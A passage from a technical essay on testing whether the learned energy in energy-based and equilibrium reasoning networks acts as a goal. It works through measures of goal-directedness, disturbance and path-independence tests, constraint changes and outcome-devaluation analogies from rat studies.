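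A retrained control tests whether training can produce an equally good solver without an energy, while a frozen control tests whether the network already trained depends on its energy. The retrained control may succeed even if the original network relies entirely on its energy, because there may be more than one way to solve the task. It may also fail only because the developers tuned the training settings for the energy-based design. In the frozen control, a reversed or shuffled slope soon carries the state into regions that training never covered, where the network might fail for reasons unrelated to the energy. Smaller changes, such as reversing only the last few steps, reduce this problem.

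### What to record at every step

At each step, experimenters need to record the energy, the size of its gradient (the slope across all the state variables), how far the state moved, and task success.

How far a state moves may not match the size of the gradient. Noise moves a state even where the gradient is zero, and a tiny step size keeps it nearly still where the gradient is large. Chen and colleagues also keep their model's state on the surface of a sphere, so they measure only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface. At the point on the sphere where the energy is lowest, the full gradient may still be large because it can point off the sphere.

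The researcher measures task success by decoding each intermediate state and checking it against the rules. If the gradient vanishes but the answer is wrong, that suggests a spurious minimum. Energy that keeps falling under a constant gradient is the pattern of System B.

Chen and colleagues logged energy, gradient and movement on Sudoku, and separated the runs by whether the final grid was correct. Successful runs reached lower energies and nearly stopped, while failed runs had larger gradients and kept moving. This is consistent with the energy acting as a goal, but the convergence term in their training loss rewards this pattern, so on ordinary runs it may show only that this part of the training worked.

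The researcher should also switch off any rule that stops a run when the gradient is small. Under such a rule, every run that stops early ends with a small gradient, whatever it would have done next. For a similar reason, the researcher should log every run, not only the one with the lowest energy.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Some researchers have proposed general scores for goal-directedness, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one such score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

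In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses.

MEG first models how something pursuing this utility would behave, allowing for errors because the mouse sometimes makes them. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, MEG uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids adding further assumptions. For a single choice, this makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, at large positive β the choice is nearly always the best action, and at negative β the worst action is the most likely.

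The next step is to find the β that best predicts the actual choices, and to compare its predictions with a uniform guess among the n options:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/n)]

For the mouse, the best β is ln 2, which gives the right probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. With several decisions, the contributions add up, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

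If the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. For example, if the class is all functions of whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases matter: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and improve it by gradient ascent. The search may miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on MEG.

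MEG can give different results with a known and an unknown utility. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal behaviour each time. With the true reward as the known utility, MEG fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to hit and hitting it is weaker evidence of a goal. With an unknown utility, MEG stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal route always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function rewarding only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. A high score with an unknown utility would therefore not show that a learned energy is the goal.

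MEG also does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. We can record only whether y rises or falls at each step and treat that as the system's choice. In the ordinary run, both example systems rise ten times, which is the best way to lower their own energies, so both get the maximum score of 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. If both instead start at 5 and the utility is closeness to 3 at the end, System A approaches 3 at every step and System B moves away at every step. Both still score 6.93, because the worst possible choices are as predictable as the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this can be fixed by making the score negative when the system does worse than random, which gives System B a score of −6.93.

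The choice of target variables matters just as much. They have to exclude the system's own actions, because any system without randomness gets the maximum score if the utility may depend on those actions, which is the empty claim about utility functions again. When a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate variables, the score for those variables is provably at least as high as the score for the outcome. In a model whose decoder reads only the final internal state, MEG towards that state is therefore at least as high as MEG towards the decoded answer, so a high score for the state does not show that the system is directed at the answer.

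Computing MEG also requires running other policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same environment, which may take too much compute for large systems. MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions observed, so the researcher would have to recompute it under each test's changed conditions. A low score may reflect limited capability rather than the lack of a goal.

### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with chance, but the main rival explanations are mechanisms, which can be very predictable. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with mechanisms directly. A device is a rule that turns past inputs and outputs into the next output. An agent is a utility function, from which an observer works out the best actions in a given environment. Because real agents make mistakes, each agent takes a non-optimal action with probability ε, and the calculation averages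 over all values of ε.

The observer lists possible devices and possible agents and gives each a prior weight. The weighted average of the probabilities that the devices assign to the observed behaviour is M_devices, and M_agents is the same average for the agents. If the two classes start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agents / (M_agents + M_devices)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agents had four possible goals, one per balloon. The devices chose each move based on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle, which allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent description by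 about 940 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because so few mechanical rules would have got it there at all.

The result depends on which agents and devices the observer lists. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When agents had to keep one goal throughout, the device description was favored by about a trillion to one. When agents could change goals, the agent description was favored by about 700 trillion to one. The method also considers only agents and devices, with no option for "neither". It gave 100 random moves a 92% probability of coming from a device, although both classes predicted them badly.

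Weighting every possible program by its length would remove the need for a hand-made list, but nobody can compute that prior in full. The prior also includes a program that works out what an agent would do, so devices can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra program length.

A high agent probability is only weak evidence about what is inside a system. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current board, yet "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than its weights. They consider Dennett's thermostat a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. System A is much the same, since "replace y with 0.7y + 0.9" and "go to 3" are similarly short, so whether it counts as an agent would depend largely on the prior weights.

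### A score from random goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require a list of likely goals. It compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. In a variant, only a few states carry reward, which should favour policies that plan further ahead.

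Nobody can go through all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each method. If the classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p), so p = 0.9 gives a score of 9.

The classifier may learn some other difference between the two groups, and one of Xu and Rivera's checks suggests that it did. They took policies trained on a taxi-driving game and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the classifier's ratings, but they stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers measured how often a policy stays in the same state. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed set of goal-directed systems to check such a measure against. Even a perfect measure of this kind would fit our question poorly, because it rates a policy against many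 reward functions at once, and we want to know about one particular energy function.

### Scoring one run

The hypothesis that a learned energy function acts as a goal is narrow enough to test with a simpler score, the likelihood ratio. Each explanation predicts an endpoint, and the ratio compares how probable the observed endpoint is under each explanation.

Suppose an unknown system is either System A or System B, and we start it at −1. After ten steps of the usual size, System A would be at 3 − 4 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.89, and System B at −1 + 2.916, or about 1.92. We observe 2.8, and earlier measurements have shown errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.25. The ratio is

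exp([(2.8 − 1.916)² − (2.8 − 2.887)²] / (2 × 0.25²)) ≈ 488

so the observation favours System A by nearly 500 to 1. If the two were equally likely beforehand, System A now has a probability of 99.8%. The same observation after the ordinary start at 0 gives a ratio of 1.001, because both systems would then end near 2.92. Even a thousand such runs would hardly help us tell them apart.

The ratio depends heavily on the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the ratio would be less than 5 to 1, so the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from repeated runs before the test. Ratios from several runs can be multiplied only if the runs' errors are independent, and runs of one network on similar puzzles may well share the same error.

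A large ratio can also favour an explanation that is wrong. An endpoint of 5 would overwhelmingly favour System A over System B, even though it is more than eight standard deviations from System A's prediction. The scoring rule therefore needs to count a result against both systems when it is too far from both predictions, such as more than three standard deviations.

In a trained network, we can get the goal reading's prediction from a separate search for minima, and the prediction for a route of fixed length from the replay control. The test can't distinguish the goal reading from a rival that predicts the same endpoint. For example, the program that repeatedly replaces y with 0.7y + 0.9 has no energy, but it also goes from −1 to 2.89, so the ratio between it and System A is exactly 1. Reversing the sign of the energy would distinguish them, because System A would move away from 3 and the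 program's behavior would not change.

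## First test: disturbing the state and the starting point

If the minima of the energy determine where a run ends, a disturbed run should still end at one of them. The first test checks this by changing the starting point, the state partway through the run, the step size, or the update algorithm, while keeping the problem and the weights the same.

### Pushing the two example systems

Suppose Systems A and B take their usual ten steps, which bring both to about 2.92. We then subtract 1 from each candidate and let both systems run for ten more steps. System A climbs back from 1.915 to 2.97, while System B goes from 1.916 to 4.83.

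System B would have kept moving without the push, so its result combines that movement with the push's effect. To separate them, the researcher also runs an undisturbed copy of each system for the same total number of steps. After 20 undisturbed steps, System A is at 2.998 and System B is at 5.832. The push therefore changed System A's endpoint by 0.028 and System B's by the full 1. Each of System A's steps removes 30% of the remaining displacement, so less than 3% is left after ten steps. System B's slope is the same everywhere, so the push does not change its updates. If the system adds random noise, both runs should use the same random draws, so that any difference between them comes from the push.

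Other disturbances give similar results:

| Disturbance | System A ends at | System B ends at |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten steps of size 0.3 from 0) | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Start at 5 | 3.06 | 7.92 |
| Push by −1 after step 5, then finish the ten steps | 2.75 | 1.92 |
| Double the step size | 3.00 | 5.83 |
| Halve the step size and take 20 steps | 2.88 | 2.92 |

The last change doesn't distinguish the systems, because System B's endpoint depends only on the product of the step size and the number of steps. But halving the step size without adding steps would be an unfair test of System A, which would only reach 2.41. It is better to let every run continue until it settles, up to some generous limit. The push after step 5 has a milder form of the same problem, because System A has only five steps left to recover and about 17% of the push remains at the end.

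A researcher can also replace the descent with a different solver. Newton's method uses both the slope and the curvature of the energy to jump to where the slope should be zero. It takes System A to 3 in one step from any start, but it cannot take a step in System B, where the curvature is zero. Solvers of this kind may stop anywhere the slope is zero, including at a peak or a saddle point. To check whether the solver has found a minimum, the researcher can push the state slightly and resume ordinary descent.

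### How hard to push

A push has to be larger than the error the researcher will accept. If ending within 0.1 of the minimum counts as a success, a push of 0.05 may prove nothing, because a candidate already close to the minimum could stay within 0.1 of it without moving back.

A large enough push can also make the candidate end at a different minimum. The energy ¼(y² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, with a peak between them at 0. If we push a candidate from 1 to 0.2, it returns to 1. If we push it to −0.2, it descends to −1. The starting points that lead to a minimum make up its basin, so the second push moved the candidate from one basin to another.

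A run that crosses into another basin is still consistent with the goal reading if it ends at a minimum. The researcher should therefore score each run by its distance from the nearest minimum. This scoring is too lenient if the energy has many minima. For example, if minima were 0.2 units apart, every state would be within 0.1 of one. The researcher can guard against this by checking how many states pass without any descent.

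Basin size still matters, because a minimum has little influence over where runs end if the system returns to it only after tiny pushes. The researcher can try a range of push sizes and plot how often the system returns to the original minimum, reaches another one, or reaches none at each size. Only runs that reach no minimum count against the goal reading.

The direction of the push is harder to choose in a real network. If an internal state has 10,000 variables, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each moves the state a total distance of about 10, possibly into a region that training never covered. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, had this problem with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. Pushing the state in an arbitrary direction typically made the model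 unstable. A few pushes helped it solve puzzles it had failed before, but Ren and Liu found no reliable way to produce this effect.

### Path independence

One way to apply a large but realistic push is to start the system from a state it reached on another problem. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) bases a measure on this idea. The paper studies equilibrium models, which repeatedly apply the same function f to an internal state z, z ← f(x, z), to try to reach a fixed point. These models have no energy function.

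They call a network path independent if, for a given problem, it settles into the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. This behaviour is usually a fixed point, but it can also be a repeating cycle. Their two simplest examples closely resemble Systems A and B. The update x ← (x + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any start, whereas the result of x ← x + 1 depends on the start and the number of steps.

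The Asymptotic Alignment score measures path independence. For two problems, the procedure is:

1. Run both problems from the usual start, often a state of all zeros, and record where each ends.
2. Run both again, starting each problem from the other's end state.
3. For each problem, compute the cosine similarity between its two end states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is the average.

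Anil and colleagues used larger batches and about ten starts per problem. Swapping end states makes the test demanding because each run begins at a finished answer to the wrong problem, so a system that mostly keeps its first guess would do badly. Sun and colleagues made a swap of this kind when they gave shuffled solutions to an energy-based model.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the states. Anil and colleagues chose it partly so they could compare networks whose states differ in scale, and they got similar results with three other measures of directional agreement. But the score is useless for systems with one variable, because any two positive numbers have a cosine similarity of 1. A test of a learned energy also needs to measure the distance between states.

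The score also doesn't always match the goal reading. A system with the two-minimum energy above can score low even though every run ends at a minimum, and a network that ignored the problem and always went to the same state would score perfectly.

To find out whether the swaps were missing something, Anil and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the starting state that would change the result most, with no limit on how far away it could be. They did this for two networks on each of two tasks, finding a path through a 13 × 13 maze and computing prefix sums. (In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.)

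| Network | Score with swapped starts | Accuracy | Score with worst start found | Accuracy with worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Maze, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sum, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sum, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The first maze network solved 87% of the mazes from its usual start and none from the worst starts, so a network can be accurate under ordinary conditions and still depend almost entirely on its starting point. The comparison with the path-independent networks is not quite even, though, because they could take up to 500 steps, while the path-dependent ones ran for only 11 or 12, since more steps made them less accurate. A short run gives any system less chance to recover. For example, System A would be at about −10.9 if it started at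 −1,000 and stopped after 12 steps.

Anil and colleagues then asked whether path independence predicts accuracy on problems harder than those in training. They trained prefix-sum networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on strings of up to 256 bits. They also trained maze networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on larger ones. They varied the networks' depth, the learning rate, the solver and the method of computing gradients. When the networks had enough steps at test time, those with higher path-independence scores were consistently more accurate. They found the same pattern in networks trained to classify blurred images of digits, invert matrices and copy the features of a graph's edges.

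Since some other factor might have produced both the high scores and the accuracy, they also retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks in ways designed to change the score. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the score and the accuracy, as did varying the number of steps at random. Adding a penalty for reaching similar end states from different random starts lowered both. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, although random starts also add variety to the training, which might improve accuracy by itself.

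Path independence does not require the state to stop moving. One maze network scored 0.99 with each of two solvers. On many mazes it ended in a small cycle under plain iteration, but its answers were still correct at least 99.9% of the time. A cycle in an energy-based model needs investigation, because descent with small enough steps never returns to an earlier energy. The steps may just be too large. System A, for example, alternates between 0 and 6 forever with a step size of exactly 2, but settles at 3 with any smaller step size. If a cycle persists however small the steps are, the updates are not following the slope of a single fixed energy.

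### Correct answers that do not hold

Wang and colleagues introduced HRM in 2025 and designed it around a fixed point. Its training method computes weight changes from only the latest update, a shortcut justified by assuming that the state stops changing once the answer is correct. Ren and Liu found that this assumption held on the very hard Sudoku puzzles HRM was trained for. HRM solved 55% of these puzzles, and once it reached a solution, the remaining updates did not change the answer.

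They then gave HRM much easier puzzles, made by erasing one row or even a single cell from a completed grid. It often found the answer in the first few updates and then kept changing its state until the answer was wrong. It held correct answers only about 75% of the time, and sometimes it never reached the right answer on a puzzle with only one empty cell. The network's own updates moved the state away from the right answer without any outside disturbance, so on these puzzles the correct state was not a fixed point and therefore not an attractor.

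Ren and Liu attribute the failure to training only on very hard puzzles, which gave the network little practice at staying put near a solution. When they added copies of the training puzzles with some of the hidden cells filled in, the drift disappeared and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose to 59.9%. A disturbance test that used only hard puzzles would not have revealed the failure, so the test needs to include problems both easier and harder than those in training.

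For harder puzzles, Ren and Liu mapped where different starting states lead. They took a puzzle on which HRM stays at a wrong answer for many updates before jumping to the right one, and started HRM from many points on a two-dimensional slice of its internal state space. The slice contained two attracting points, one correct and one misleading, with a clear boundary between their regions. HRM produced the solution in one or two updates when it started nearer the correct point, but got stuck for a long and unpredictable time, or permanently, when it started nearer the misleading one.

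The misleading point may not be an "attractor" in the strict sense. HRM's updates are deterministic, and a deterministic system cannot leave the basin of a stable fixed point once it has entered. If the state lingers near the misleading point and then jumps away, either it was never in the basin or the point is unstable in some direction. Ren and Liu observed that these jumps are at right angles to the earlier movement, which suggests an unstable direction outside the two-dimensional slice. Pushing the state only within that slice could therefore make the point look much more stable than it is.

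They also disturbed the system without touching its internal state, by relabelling the digits of each Sudoku puzzle. Changing every 1 to a 5, and so on, gives an equivalent puzzle whose solution converts directly back to the original's. Running HRM on nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and taking a majority vote of the answers raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. The vote would not have helped if HRM had always ended in equivalent states, so its final state depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, even though its training data included relabelled puzzles.

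### Training for stable end states

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) used disturbances to make a network of the same general kind more stable. Earlier models of this type usually started every run from the same internal state. An Equilibrium Reasoner starts each training run from random noise, and every update adds a little more noise. This trains the network to recover from small disturbances. At test time, it can also run many times from different random starts.

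With the usual number of updates and one run per puzzle, these changes raised accuracy from 84.8% to 86.4% on hard Sudoku puzzles and from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes with a single shortest path. They also made the answers depend much less on the starting point. For each puzzle, Huang and colleagues compared the fraction of correct answers over 128 restarts with the result of one run. The average gap fell from 3.58 to 0.13 percentage points on Sudoku and from 28.60 to 1.33 on mazes.

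Huang and colleagues call this gap a measure of path independence, but it measures something different from the Asymptotic Alignment score. If a network solves a puzzle from half of its starting points, the gap for that puzzle is 50 points. If every answer is wrong, the gap is zero, even if the answers all differ. The gap cannot show whether two runs with the same answer ended in the same internal state. The gap is therefore good evidence that the answers became more reliable, but much weaker evidence about attractors.

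To look at the end states more directly, they ran the network from 512 random starts on a sample of 256 Sudoku puzzles and projected the paths onto two dimensions. They describe four kinds of result. On some puzzles, every attractor the network reached gave a wrong answer. On others, correct and wrong attractors coexisted, and which one the network reached depended on the start. Some puzzles had a correct attractor that few starts reached, and others had one that nearly all starts reached. The network can settle in all four cases, even when its answer is wrong.

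*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, a network that repeatedly revises a candidate answer, taking its own previous answer as an input. After ordinary training, the network often settled confidently on wrong Sudoku grids, and the size of its final changes did not indicate whether an answer was right. The researchers then trained the same architecture on answers that it had produced over many rounds of revision. After this training, small final changes identified correct answers almost perfectly, and the network solved 99.2% of the puzzles on average, up from 32.6%.

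Huang and colleagues also show when a small final update means that the state is close to a fixed point. Suppose that every update within a basin multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, where L is less than 1. Then

distance to the fixed point ≤ size of the next update / (1 − L)

For System A, L is 0.7. At 2.915 its next step would be 0.0255, and 0.0255/0.3 is 0.085, which is exactly the distance left to 3. For System B, L is 1, so the formula gives no limit, however small its steps are. The researcher can estimate L by tracking the distance between a pushed state and its undisturbed twin. But a few pushes give only a lower bound on L, because the distance may shrink more slowly in an untried direction.

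### Stable end states without an energy

The networks in these 2022 and 2026 experiments all compute their next state directly, without computing an energy and descending it. Yet many of them return to the same end state from distant starts, and on some tasks they also match or beat energy-based models. Anil and colleagues' best equilibrium models equalled Du and colleagues' energy-based model at inverting matrices and outperformed it at copying edge features. Passing a disturbance test is therefore evidence of an attractor, but not yet evidence that an energy is acting as a goal. That evidence has to come from the controls, especially the matched model without an energy and the test with the energy's sign reversed.

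Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may be lowering an energy after all, one that nobody built into it. Their candidate is the number of rule conflicts in the current grid:

conflicts = sum over all rows, columns and boxes, and over the digits 1 to 9, of max(0, count − 1)

where "count" is how often the digit appears in that row, column or box. A row with two sevens adds 1, and a row with three adds 2. When they computed this number for the grids that HRM's internal states decode to, the misleading attractor was at a shallow local minimum. On the line from there to the correct attractor, the number of conflicts rose slightly and then fell to zero. HRM would then be stuck for the same reason that descent gets stuck, because every small change makes things worse.

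Theorems such as Conley's guarantee that some function that decreases over time will fit a system like this, so finding one is not surprising. The conflict count is better than a function invented from the run, because it comes from the rules of Sudoku and could have failed to fit. It also meets Ren and Liu's requirement that the function not use the correct answer, which HRM can't access while it runs. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that HRM implements an optimization algorithm on the conflict count.

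The conflict count also ignores the puzzle's clues. Every legal Sudoku grid has zero conflicts, even if it contradicts the given digits, so minimizing conflicts alone would not lead HRM to the solution of a particular puzzle. The architecture does not supply the missing constraint, because HRM can overwrite given digits. And because the count is a whole number that changes only when a cell decodes to a different digit, most small movements of the internal state leave it unchanged, with no slope to follow. If HRM is minimizing something, it would have to be a smoother quantity that includes the clues, and many such quantities would have local minima in about the same places.

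A researcher could test the idea more strictly by giving HRM tiny pushes in many pairs of directions and running the symmetry check that the spiral failed. Under ordinary gradient descent, nudging variable a changes the next step in b by exactly as much as nudging b changes the next step in a. A clear asymmetry would rule out plain descent on any smooth function of the state, although descent with some unusual measure of distance would remain possible. The check is pointless for a network explicitly programmed to do gradient descent, since such a network would always pass.

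### A ball in a bowl

From the 1950s, the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by recovery from disturbance. They treated purpose as a pattern in behaviour that needs no conscious intention. On their accounts, a goal-directed system keeps heading for the same end when something interferes (persistence), and it can reach that end by different routes from different circumstances (plasticity). A bird that returns to its nest after the wind has blown it off course shows both. These accounts gave biologists a respectable way to talk about the goals of an organ or an animal without attributing foresight to it.

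The standard counterexample is a ball in a bowl. The ball settles at the bottom wherever we release it and however often we knock it up the side, so it has persistence and plasticity, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

Nagel answered that in a goal-directed system, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. A room can cool while the heater stays off, so the temperature alone doesn't determine the heater's response. The force on the ball, however, follows directly from the ball's position. By this standard, descent on an energy looks more like the ball. In System A, the correction is the slope y − 3, which is the displacement from the minimum.

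According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen proposed a version of the persistence account in 2023 that treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of the basin of an attractor. Persistence and plasticity follow from this definition. Heylighen excludes the ball by requiring the system to be far from equilibrium, as living things are when they use energy to maintain themselves. This requirement is hard to apply to neural networks because a computer uses electricity at every step, so a simulated ball on a laptop might qualify when a real one does not. As an alternative, the paper considers ranking the ball and more complex systems on one scale by the complexity of their attractors. It leaves open whether the shape of the basins is enough for a general measure.

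Other definitions are weaker or much stronger. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) requires that a system stay in its goal state forever once it enters it. This is weaker than requiring recovery from a push, since a ball balanced exactly on a peak would also stay there. HRM fails even this condition on some easy puzzles, where it reaches the solution and then leaves it. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas a living thing's most basic goal is to keep itself in existence. No Sudoku solver comes close to meeting that standard, and passing a disturbance test would not bring it any closer.

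The goal reading is true of the ball. Its energy is its height, friction lets it settle, and the lowest point of the bowl determines where it ends up. This is less of a problem here than it was for the philosophers, because the goal reading is only about what fixes the endpoint, not whether the system wants to get there. Unlike HRM, the ball also has an energy that we can measure without watching where it rolls. We can find the lowest point of the bowl with a ruler before releasing the ball.

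## Second test: changing the constraints

The second test changes which answers are good or allowed, then checks whether the system ends at the new minimum of the learned energy, as it should if the energy acts as a goal. In a small problem, the researcher can find this minimum without running the system's own descent by computing the energy of every candidate. To predict where the system would end if the energy acts as a heuristic, the researcher takes the updates from an ordinary run and replays them under the new constraint. The researcher records both predictions before the test run, and picks a different change if the predictions are closer together than the accepted error.

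### Four ways to change a problem

The easiest change is a new input, such as a different Sudoku puzzle. It is also the weakest test, because a network can learn to follow its input even if its energy has no minimum. Suppose both example systems take the correct answer's position as an input c, so that System A has the energy ½(y − c)² and System B has the energy −0.324cy. Setting c = 3 gives the energies we have used so far. After ten steps from 0, both systems are at about 0.972c, so if we change c from 3 to 6, both end near 5.83, even though System B's energy still has no minimum. An ordinary network that computes its answer in one pass could also follow the change if its training covered similar inputs.

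Changing the input partway through a run is more informative. If c changes to 6 after step 10 and both systems take ten more steps, System A ends at 5.91 and System B at 8.75. System B ends farther from 6 because its slope only sets how far it travels, and it is no longer starting from 0.

The other three kinds of change leave the network's input alone, so a learned mapping from inputs to answers has nothing to follow:

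- Adding an energy term means adding a new function of y to the learned energy and descending on the sum.
- Forbidding a region means that whenever a step leaves the allowed region, the program moves the candidate back to the nearest allowed point.
- Making the old answer worthless means raising the energy around the old minimum, or removing that one answer, while the alternatives keep their energies.

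The particular constraint matters as much as its kind. If we allow only y ≤ 2, both systems rise to 2 and stop, so the test doesn't distinguish them. System B stops because the constraint gives its energy, −0.972y, a minimum at 2. If we allow only y ≥ 4 and move the start to 4, System A stays at 4, the allowed point closest to 3, while System B continues to 6.92.

| Change | Minimum System A should reach | System A ends at | System B ends at |
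|---|---|---|---|
| Input c changed to 6 | 6 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Only y ≤ 2 allowed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only y ≥ 4 allowed, start at 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.92 |
| −2y added | 5 | 4.86 | 8.92 |
| Hump added at 3, start at 5 | 4.18 | 4.18 | 8.20 |

The hump in the last row is 2·exp(−(y − 3)²/2). It turns System A's old minimum into a peak with a new minimum on each side, at 1.82 and 4.18. The starting point matters here too, because from 0 the near side of the hump would eventually stop System B as well, at about 1.5. A barrier across the route will stop any system that moves, so the researcher should look for a constraint that leaves the usual route open and moves the minimum off it.

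### Energies with the same minimum

The energies ½(y − 3)² and ¼(y − 3)⁴ both have their only minimum at 3, so we cannot tell them apart by disturbing the system. Adding −2y to each moves their minima to different points. The added term has a slope of −2, so each new minimum is where the original energy's slope is 2. The slope of the first energy, y − 3, equals 2 at y = 5. The slope of the second, (y − 3)³, equals 2 at y = 3 + ∛2, or about 4.26.

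The size of the added term matters. Adding −y instead would move both minima to 4, which would not distinguish the two energies. Adding −0.001y would move the first minimum to 3.001 and the second to 3.1. If the researcher tries a series of sizes, each endpoint shows where the original slope has a particular value, and together the endpoints trace the shape of the energy around its minimum.

This also rules out some of the functions that a critic could invent for System A. If we add −2y to (y − 3)²/0.51, the function that Massera's recipe produced, the minimum moves to 3.51, but System A goes to 5. The comparison only works if the step size is known, because doubling an energy and halving the step size produces the same moves. In an energy-based model, the step size is in the code. The test still cannot show that a program computes an energy at all, because the program that replaces y with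 0.7y + 0.9 would also end at 5 if we added 0.6 to every update.

When the energies are learned, the researcher has to choose a weight for the added term because, as Dai and Du point out, separately trained energies have no common scale. If −2y has weight w, System A's minimum moves to 3 + 2w, so a researcher who chose w after the run could match any endpoint. The researcher should therefore set the weight before the test, using other problems.

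### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists use a similar test to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021), a review, says that animals perform goal-directed actions with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits more automatically, without one. With enough practice, an action can become a habit. Both kinds of pressing produce food, so we can't tell which kind it is by watching a trained rat press the lever.

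Outcome devaluation separates them by making the food worthless after training. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food regardless of whether they pressed. They then conditioned the experimental group to avoid the food from the lever and the control group to avoid the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, they did this by injecting the rats after the food with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

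The experimental group pressed less than the control group. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food. The control group rules out a general drop in activity caused by illness. In a later session where pressing produced food again, Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two aversions were about equally strong. They got the same result in a second experiment that strictly alternated the two foods within each session instead of giving them on separate days.

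The design applies fairly directly to learned energies. The weights stay frozen, and the system gets no feedback about whether its answer is right. A control run raises the energy by the same amount away from the old answer, to check that any change in the endpoint comes from devaluing that answer and not just from altering the energy.

The researcher also needs to check that the devaluation worked. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013), devaluing the food reduced how often rats went to the place where it arrived, but did not reduce their lever pressing during the unrewarded test. This showed that the food had lost its value and the pressing was a habit. For a learned energy, the equivalent check is that the old answer is no longer a minimum.

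The amount of training can change the result. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) used a milder form of devaluation, letting mice fill up on one flavour of a liquid food before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on another. A network's result might also change during training, so it applies only to the weights tested.

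Different parts of the same behaviour can also give different results. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Eight received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, which devalued the sugar, and eight received it six hours later, which did not. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats for which the sugar had been devalued performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, the first action also declined if the rats had tasted the sugar again before the test. Apparently, they had to experience the new value before it could affect the first action. A model that both descends on an energy and ranks the endpoints can give a similarly split result. If the researcher changes only the energy used for ranking, the model's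 selection among the endpoints will change, but the descent will still lead to the old minimum.

The analogy has a limit. In a rat, we don't know whether the value of the food affects pressing at all. In an energy-based model, the programmers made the updates depend on the energy, so changing the energy will certainly affect them, but we don't know whether the run will reach the new minimum.

### Removing the best answer

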